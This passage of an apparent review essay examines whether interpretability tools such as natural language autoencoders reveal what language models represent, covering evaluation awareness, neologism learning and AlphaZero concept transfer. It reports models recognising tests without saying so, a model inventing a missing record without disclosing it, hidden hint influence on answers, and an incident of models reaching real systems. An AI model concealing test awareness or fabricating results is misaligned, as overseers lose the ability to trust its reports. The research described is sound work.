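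The researchers concluded that the method can detect when a model is aware of a test but doesn't say so. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, think this goes too far. They distinguish the part of a text that identifies a state from the part that characterizes it. In their example, a text claims that a state responds to apologetic words such as "unfortunately" and that it is the model's decision to break bad news gently. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. The second is about what the state does, but it improves the score only if it brings the reconstructor's estimate closer to the activation, whether or not it is true. Similarly, a witness can describe a man's shirt well enough for the police to pick him out and still be wrong about what he did.

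If the verbalizer writes that the model believes it is being tested, the text may correctly pick out a state that is present in evaluations and mostly absent elsewhere. But evaluation prompts also tend to look artificial, with neat options and unlikely stories about engineers. A state that tracked only this artificiality would appear in the same transcripts and would also weaken when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. So most of the evidence fits "This prompt looks artificial" just as well as "I am being tested".

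We had the same difficulty with the dog and its bone. "This bone is mine" and "I have this bone and will fight for it" both pick out the state the dog is in when it growls. The first was a poor choice because it implied things about other dogs' bones that the animal experiments gave no sign of. "I am being tested" likewise implies something about why the prompt exists, and evidence that a state is present in tests doesn't show that the state has this content. The choice of words isn't strong evidence either, even though this sentence, unlike the sentences about the dog, came from a copy of the model itself and so sounds like a confession. The verbalizer learned its way of writing from summaries by yet another model.

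Šekrst and Geld read the experiment with odd and even numbers the same way. It shows that changing a state changes the model's choice, but not whether the state was a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or a tendency to give certain answers.

### Recognizing the state, missing the facts

Several studies from October and November 2026 test whether the texts do more than identify a state. Denamganaï used about 95 real conversations each with Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. For each conversation, a model wrote short true descriptions, then made false versions of each by changing one or two claims. For example, a question about trademarks might become one about copyright. A judge, also a language model, read the verbalizer's text and tried to pick the true description from a set that also held up to eight false ones.

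The judge can sometimes spot the false descriptions without any evidence, so Denamganaï also gave it texts from the wrong conversations and measured how much better it did with the right ones. For Qwen, the judge ranked the true description above a false one 61.5% of the time with the right text and 56.3% with the wrong one. The right text therefore closed (61.5 − 56.3) ÷ (100 − 56.3), or about 12%, of the gap to a perfect score. For Gemma, it closed about 25%. A judge that read the conversation itself closed 92% to 100%. But when the false descriptions came from entirely different conversations, most of the methods that used Qwen's texts or activations closed 58% to 74% of the gap. The texts were much better at showing which conversation an activation came from than at showing what was true of it.

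Not all of this loss happens in translation. A probe that read Qwen's activations directly closed only about 17% of the gap, which suggests that many of the details weren't there to translate, or at least weren't easy to find. Denamganaï's second experiment deals with this problem by checking whether a probe can find the information in the activations. Qwen and Gemma answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, such as a professor's opinion. In some cases the hint changed the model's answer, and in others the model would have given that answer anyway. Given activations from one case of each kind, the probe correctly identified which was which 72% to 73% of the time for Qwen and 76% to 87% for Gemma, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet none of the 465 texts for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint, so the English left out information about what had caused the answer,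 even though it was in the activations.

Using the model Qwen3-8B, Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether the texts reveal that a misleading hint caused a wrong answer. Performance stopped improving after 100 of 500 rounds of training, and attempts to improve the method didn't help. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done without the hint. Denamganaï's probe makes this less likely as a general explanation, though the models and tasks were different.

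The texts did better in some of Bazzani and Mossing's other tests. They asked Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age group, the period of a piece of prose and the native language of an essay's writer. With almost every wording of the question, the model guessed better from the verbalizer's texts than from the original passage. The activations evidently contained information that the model didn't use when asked directly, and some of it survived translation. In another test, a broken tool made a task impossible, and the model invented the missing record without disclosing it. Some of the verbalizer's texts then contained phrases like "mock license records". This is closer to a test of a characterizing claim, because the researchers knew that the record was invented and that the model hadn't mentioned it. Texts for honest transcripts gave a false alarm only about 1% of the time, although the results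 varied a lot between training runs.

Bazzani and Mossing also found that the text can become less useful as the reconstruction improves. Results on all their tests improved during the first 100 rounds. After that, the reconstructions kept improving, but the texts became worse at revealing the period of the prose and the method behind a mathematical answer. The verbalizer may have replaced this information with something more helpful to the reconstructor.

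There is good evidence that the verbalizer's words depend on the activation itself, at least for single concepts, and not just on a guess about the passage it came from. Denamganaï cites a finding by Audrey Anurin that the released autoencoders act largely as summarizers. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tested the verbalizer on activations that didn't come from any passage. The researchers took the activation for "king", subtracted the one for "man" and added the one for "woman", and did the same with some 30,000 other combinations. If activations and words correspond systematically, the text should mention "queen". At the most informative position, the expected word appeared in 80% to 87% of the texts for four models, and the subtracted word almost never appeared. The activation for "woman" might have led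 to "queen" by itself, so the researchers also looked at cases where the last word alone never led to the expected one. The combination still did so 77% to 82% of the time. The experiment didn't test longer claims about what a state does.

### Telling the candidates apart

To find out whether "I am being tested" is the right translation of the state, researchers would need prompts where the candidate sentences lead to different predictions about whether the state is present. The two coding sessions about designing evaluations suggest a third candidate, "This is about testing". In the invented examples below, "yes" means the state should be present if the sentence expresses its content.

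| Prompt | "I am being tested" | "This prompt looks artificial" | "This is about testing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark question | yes | yes | no |
| Ordinary request from a user | no | no | no |
| Natural-looking request from a firm that the model knows exists only in tests | yes | no | no |
| Real customer's request, pasted in as a stilted form | no | yes | no |
| Developer's request for help with testing another model | no | no | yes |

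Comparing evaluations with ordinary use mostly covers the first two rows, which can't distinguish "I am being tested" from "This prompt looks artificial", but the third and fourth rows can. Researchers should also measure the state directly, for instance with a probe, because the verbalizer might use the word "test" for several different states.

The steering experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues already gives some evidence for "I am being tested" over "This prompt looks artificial". They found the direction for being tested by comparing a prompt that told the model it was being tested with a matching prompt that didn't. If the two prompts looked equally artificial, the direction should have little to do with artificiality. Pushing the model away from that direction made the verbalizer mention tests less often. But only one of the prompts was about testing, so the experiment doesn't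 rule out "This is about testing".

Šekrst and Geld propose checking the characterizing part of a text by editing it, as in the rhyme about the rabbit. We could change "this is a test" to "this is a real but oddly worded request" and run both versions through the reconstructor. If the two reconstructions are nearly the same, the score doesn't support either version. If they differ, we can steer the model with the difference and see whether it behaves as each version predicts. A model that no longer represents the prompt as a test should behave as it does with real users, even if the prompt still looks artificial. However, Šekrst and Geld point out in discussing the experiment with odd and even numbers that the edit may act like a new instruction, so the model might respond to what we added rather than to what was already there. Suppressing the original state without adding anything in its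 place would be a better test.

Even if the state passed all these checks, "I am being tested" might not match it exactly. "Nobody needs this answer" is true of nearly all the same prompts. The two descriptions differ when a bored user asks how many piano tuners could fit in a lighthouse, because the user doesn't need the answer but isn't testing the model. If the model treated this question just as it treats a test, "tested" would be too narrow, as "bone" may be for a dog that guards rubber toys the same way it guards bones.

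## Could a model use concepts for which people have no words?

If "I am being tested" doesn't quite fit a model's internal state, some other English sentence might. In September 2026, Pierucci and colleagues raised the more radical possibility that a language model may represent and use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. They call such a state a xeno-representation, after the Greek for "foreign". They used a counting argument to show that a model has far more possible internal distinctions than people have short descriptions, but they didn't show that any model uses a distinction for which people lack a concept.

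A model could seem alien in other ways without having a xeno-representation. It might be far better at mathematics than any person, or have goals that we find repellent, and we could still describe its abilities and goals in ordinary words. It might propose a theory that no scientist would have thought of but that scientists understand once they read it. A model with a xeno-representation could have complete access to that state and do its best to explain it, but it would still have no human concept to use.

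Pierucci and colleagues imagine an internal feature that activates for a deceptive promise, a piece of music that seems about to end but doesn't, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late step that changes the result of a computer program. We might describe what these have in common as "an expectation that turns out to be wrong". But suppose the feature stays inactive for most wrong expectations, such as Ana's expectation that the food would come quickly, and nobody can work out why. The model would then draw a finer distinction than our description does.

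### Locating a state without interpreting it

Researchers can locate the state that leads a model to refuse requests. They know how to find it in the activations, when it is active and what changing it does. They can also interpret it, because "refusal" describes well what it is about. Pierucci and colleagues argue that researchers could locate a state without being able to interpret it. A label such as "feature 4,817" would be enough to refer to it, and experiments could establish what it does. Dennett similarly thought that we could find out how a dog sorts its food without having a sentence for what the dog thinks.

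They propose three tests for a candidate:

- Researchers can find the same structure again in a defined range of contexts.
- Changing the structure has a specific effect on the model's computation or behavior, which random changes of the same size don't have.
- Attempts to put the structure into words give weak or inconsistent results, although the structure itself is stable.

Nobody has confirmed that a model uses a concept for which people have no words. Pierucci and colleagues give only hypothetical examples. They also discuss a 2026 incident in which Claude models reached real computer systems after being told that they were in a simulation, and in which the models' written reasoning may not have reflected what they represented internally. But they state that this isn't evidence of a xeno-representation.

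Even a candidate that passed all three tests might turn out to be ordinary. In Denamganaï's experiment, the texts from the natural language autoencoders never mentioned the hints, although a probe could detect their effect. A hint is an ordinary concept, but the method of translation missed it. One of the hypothetical examples is a state that makes words far apart in a text share a letter. This might baffle researchers for months, but once somebody noticed the pattern, they could describe it in a single sentence. So passing the tests would show only that nobody had described the state yet. There would be stronger evidence that nobody could describe it if people who had seen many examples of the state still couldn't learn to recognize new ones.

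### Why do researchers keep finding familiar concepts?

Researchers have found internal states linked to refusal, truth, sentiment, places and many other things that people already have words for. Pierucci and colleagues compare the lack of unfamiliar concepts among these findings to the physicist Enrico Fermi's question about why we have seen no sign of aliens in such a large universe. One explanation is that models learn mostly from text that people wrote, so they learn the same distinctions. Another is that researchers look only for familiar concepts. To train a probe for truth, they need sentences already labelled true or false. The Jacobian lens has directions only for words in the model's vocabulary. Some methods search for patterns without labels, but researchers still tend to judge the results by whether people can say what the patterns mean.

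These explanations account for different facts. Many of the familiar concepts researchers find must be in the model, because looking for a concept doesn't put it there, and in cases such as the Othello board, editing the activations changed what the model did. But the way researchers search can explain why they find so little else, since a search limited to familiar concepts won't reveal unfamiliar ones.

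Chess provides evidence that learners can come to share concepts without human text. AlphaZero, a program developed at DeepMind, learned to play far better than any person by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that they could predict many human chess concepts from its activations. A method that didn't start from human labels also found several patterns that people could interpret. Some concepts may be useful to any player, human or machine, who is trying to win at chess. However, these findings don't show how many other patterns people can't interpret.

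Models may also share fewer of our concepts if training stops rewarding them for using language as we do. Pierucci and colleagues cite work by Lee, Cho and Kiela on programs that first learned to communicate in human language and were then rewarded only for succeeding at a joint task. Their messages drifted away from ordinary language but remained useful to the programs. This weakens one reason to expect models to have familiar concepts, but it isn't evidence of alien ones, because a private code can still stand for familiar things.

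### Could a model mean something alien in plain English?

The philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, describe how an alien concept might turn up in practice. In their example, people in a community are dying younger, and nobody knows why. A data-mining system searches medical records, weather reports, traffic data and much else, and identifies a crucial factor that is present in some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high atmospheric pressure. The factor might be a disease that nobody has named yet, or it might not fit "disease", "violence" or any other category we have, in which case we would struggle even to say what sort of thing it was.

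At least we would know that the system was categorizing things, so we could study examples or look for a similar category of our own. In Cappelen and Dever's other, harder example, a system that makes maps keeps redesigning its methods until its maps mix space, time and politics in ways that no person can follow. The maps may have no parts that work like subjects and predicates. If no sentence can have their kind of content, then even (b), the reading on which some possible language has an exact sentence for every thought, is false. The content view of perception threatened (b) in the same way.

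Cappelen and Dever warn that fluent English doesn't rule out alien content. If a credit-rating system produces "Lucie is high risk", the sentence has its usual meaning in English, but the system could be using the words for a category of its own. This is only a possibility. In a later book, *Going Whole Hog* (2025), they argue that ChatGPT understands and answers questions, and they call their chapter on alien content "speculative".

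They also reject Davidson's view that nothing untranslatable could count as a language. His method of translation starts from what speakers believe and want, and an AI system might have content without having beliefs or desires. But we still know something about AI systems, which *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) describes as aliens that we have built ourselves. For example, we know that the data-mining system's job was to explain why people were dying younger.

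If we can't translate an alien content, Cappelen and Dever suggest that we could build a bridge to it by finding a content of our own that plays a similar role, which would give us an approximation. For example, "Ouch" expresses pain and "I am in pain" reports it, so their contents differ, but someone who hears either knows to help.

We could also try to acquire the content ourselves. Suppose the data-mining system flashes a red light whenever it detects the mysterious factor, and we introduce the word "gloobish". We could define it as "having the feature that makes the red light flash". Everyone would understand this definition, but it describes the feature only by its effect on the light. Or we could stipulate that "gloobish" stands for the feature itself, whatever that is. "The water is gloobish" might then have exactly the right content, just as "neutrino" has the right meaning even when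 someone who knows no physics says it. But people who say "neutrino" rely on physicists who know what neutrinos are. Cappelen and Dever doubt that we can rely on a machine in the same way if it has no knowledge as we understand it.

### Teaching a model a new word

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) recommend inventing words for machines' concepts and words to teach machines ours. They assume that people and machines sort the world differently, and expect the difference to grow as machines become better than people at more things. We could use a new word to refer to a machine's concept briefly, and combine the word with others, as we do with "house" in "houseboat" and "courthouse". A useful word is neither too specific, like a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table, nor too general, like "thing".

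Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim also think that new words would make researchers less likely to mistake a model's concepts for human ones. In 2017, OpenAI found a unit in a network whose activity roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it a "sentiment neuron". Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would write "sentiment" with a small M, for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs from what people mean by sentiment. They concede that existing words may be enough to describe any concept, if the description is long. If so, new words are convenient but not necessary, like a single word for "uncle or aunt". Their argument therefore doesn't support the claim that models have concepts that people can't describe.

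In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested a way to add words to a model's vocabulary. They gave a small model, Gemma-3-4B-IT, a new token whose starting list of numbers they copied from an unrelated word, such as "accurate". They then trained the new word on questions followed by "Give me a [new word] answer", paired with answers of a particular kind, such as flattering ones. Training changed only the new word's numbers, so the word had to draw on something the model could already do.

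The researchers trained words for seven kinds of answer, using 2,100 examples for each, and tested them on 100 new questions. They scored each word by how much of the gap it closed between the model's usual answers and the training examples. For instance, the usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the examples for "single sentence" averaged 1.2. A word that cut the average to about 2 sentences would score (42.9 − 2) ÷ (42.9 − 1.2), or 98%.

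They also asked the model what each new word meant, although they hadn't trained it to explain them. In one test, the model listed synonyms. In another, it answered twelve open-ended questions, and a stronger model, Gemini, condensed the answers into a single instruction. The researchers then replaced the new word with a synonym or the instruction to see whether it had the same effect.

| Kind of answer | New word | Description | Best synonym |
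|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| **Average** | **92%** | **83%** | **39%** |

The descriptions did surprisingly well, but similar effects don't guarantee the same content. The description for wrong answers scored 127%, so it made the answers worse than the training examples had been. The model's explanation of this word was "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers", but "The capital of Italy is Paris" is wrong even though it is complete, coherent and meaningful. Gemini may also have inferred some of the meanings from the way the model wrote, such as its flattering replies, rather than from its explanations of the words.

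Some of the synonyms a model suggests for a new word would make no sense to a person. One model learned a new word from single-sentence answers, and "lack" was among the synonyms it suggested. Hewitt and colleagues call this a machine-only synonym. When they asked the model for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. With a version of Gemini that had never been trained on the new word, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. The models use "lack" strangely, but they use it for brevity, which is a familiar concept.

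In these tests, the researchers chose human concepts and taught them to the model. Another experiment came closer to a machine's own concept by training a new word for answers that Gemini assigned a higher probability than it assigned a reference answer. The smaller model produced such answers 67% of the time when the researchers used the new word, compared with 28% when they gave it five examples instead. People can define this category and use the word to ask for answers that belong to it, but they probably couldn't recognize those answers by reading them.

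### Learning chess from AlphaZero

To understand a machine's concept, people have to learn it too. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find chess concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, then teach them to four of the world's best players. An earlier version of the study (2023) names the players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave.

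To find the concepts, the researchers compared the moves that AlphaZero planned with worse continuations that it had considered and rejected. They looked for a list of numbers, v, such that

v · z(planned) ≥ v · z(rejected)

at every step, where z is AlphaZero's activations and the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. Suppose the activations were (3, 1) for the planned move and (1, 2) for the rejected one. Then v = (1, 0) works, because it gives 3 against 1, but v = (0, 1) gives 1 against 2 and fails. The method favored lists with as many zeros as possible, to leave out anything irrelevant.

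The researchers then checked whether each concept was teachable. They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero, which rarely chose the right moves, on positions that illustrated the concept, and tested it on other positions. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. To check for novelty, they kept only the concepts that they could rebuild more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest. This is evidence that the remaining concepts are unusual in human play, but it doesn't prove that no player has had them.

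Each grandmaster first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles and tried to solve new ones. The researchers never named or described the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Player | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
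| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(The published change for the fourth player is 6 points, which would be right for 7 out of 16.) Altogether, the players solved 25% of the puzzles before studying AlphaZero's solutions and 47% afterwards. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, did equally well on 3 and got worse on 2.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a sensible square. AlphaZero planned to move the bishop elsewhere first, to provoke the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance exposed the opponent's king, which let AlphaZero sacrifice its queen a few moves later. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero planned to push forward a pawn shielding its own king. The grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles for this concept but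 two of the next four. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using the opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term and preventive goals, but they warn that this description may not fully capture it, and the description would also fit many ordinary games.

The concepts may not have caused the improvement. After seeing AlphaZero's solutions, the players may just have become more willing to consider strange moves, though Schut and colleagues point out that players this good already look for them. The study also had no comparison group. The researchers could have tested whether the particular concept mattered by teaching a player one concept and giving her puzzles for another. If she improved just as much on those, she would have learned something about AlphaZero's style but not a particular concept.

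### Has anyone expressed the concept?

If a player did learn one of AlphaZero's concepts, the puzzles and solutions put her in a position to have the thought herself, much as seeing something red for the first time did for Mary. They didn't express the concept, because none of them was a sentence with the same content.

Once she has the concept, she can name the plan "quorling" and say "White should quorl" to express what she thinks about a position. In Pruss's terms this is a strong extension of English, because she has to show people examples to explain the word. The word is also more useful than "Xyzzies", since someone else who studies the puzzles may come to understand it.

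The player may still have learned a concept that only partly overlaps with AlphaZero's, because four puzzles fit many concepts. Her wrong answers don't show whether she did, since players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another. We also can't tell whether two players would have learned the same concept, because each studied different puzzles. To find out, researchers could teach the same concept to several players, ask them to pick out new positions where it applies, and compare their choices with AlphaZero's activations.

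If people can learn a machine's concept from examples, (b) is true of thoughts that use the concept, and people can understand the sentence that makes (b) true. If they can't learn it, (b) may still be true, because a model could have a word for the concept. Neologism learning shows that a model can acquire a word for something it already does. But then only the model would understand the sentence, and people who used the word would be like someone who says "gloobish" without knowing what makes the light flash.

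Refuting (b) would require a thought whose content no sentence could have. The imagined map-making system might have such thoughts. Neither the chess study nor neologism learning could have revealed one, because both were limited to concepts that a single list of numbers can represent, and a word can stand for any such concept.
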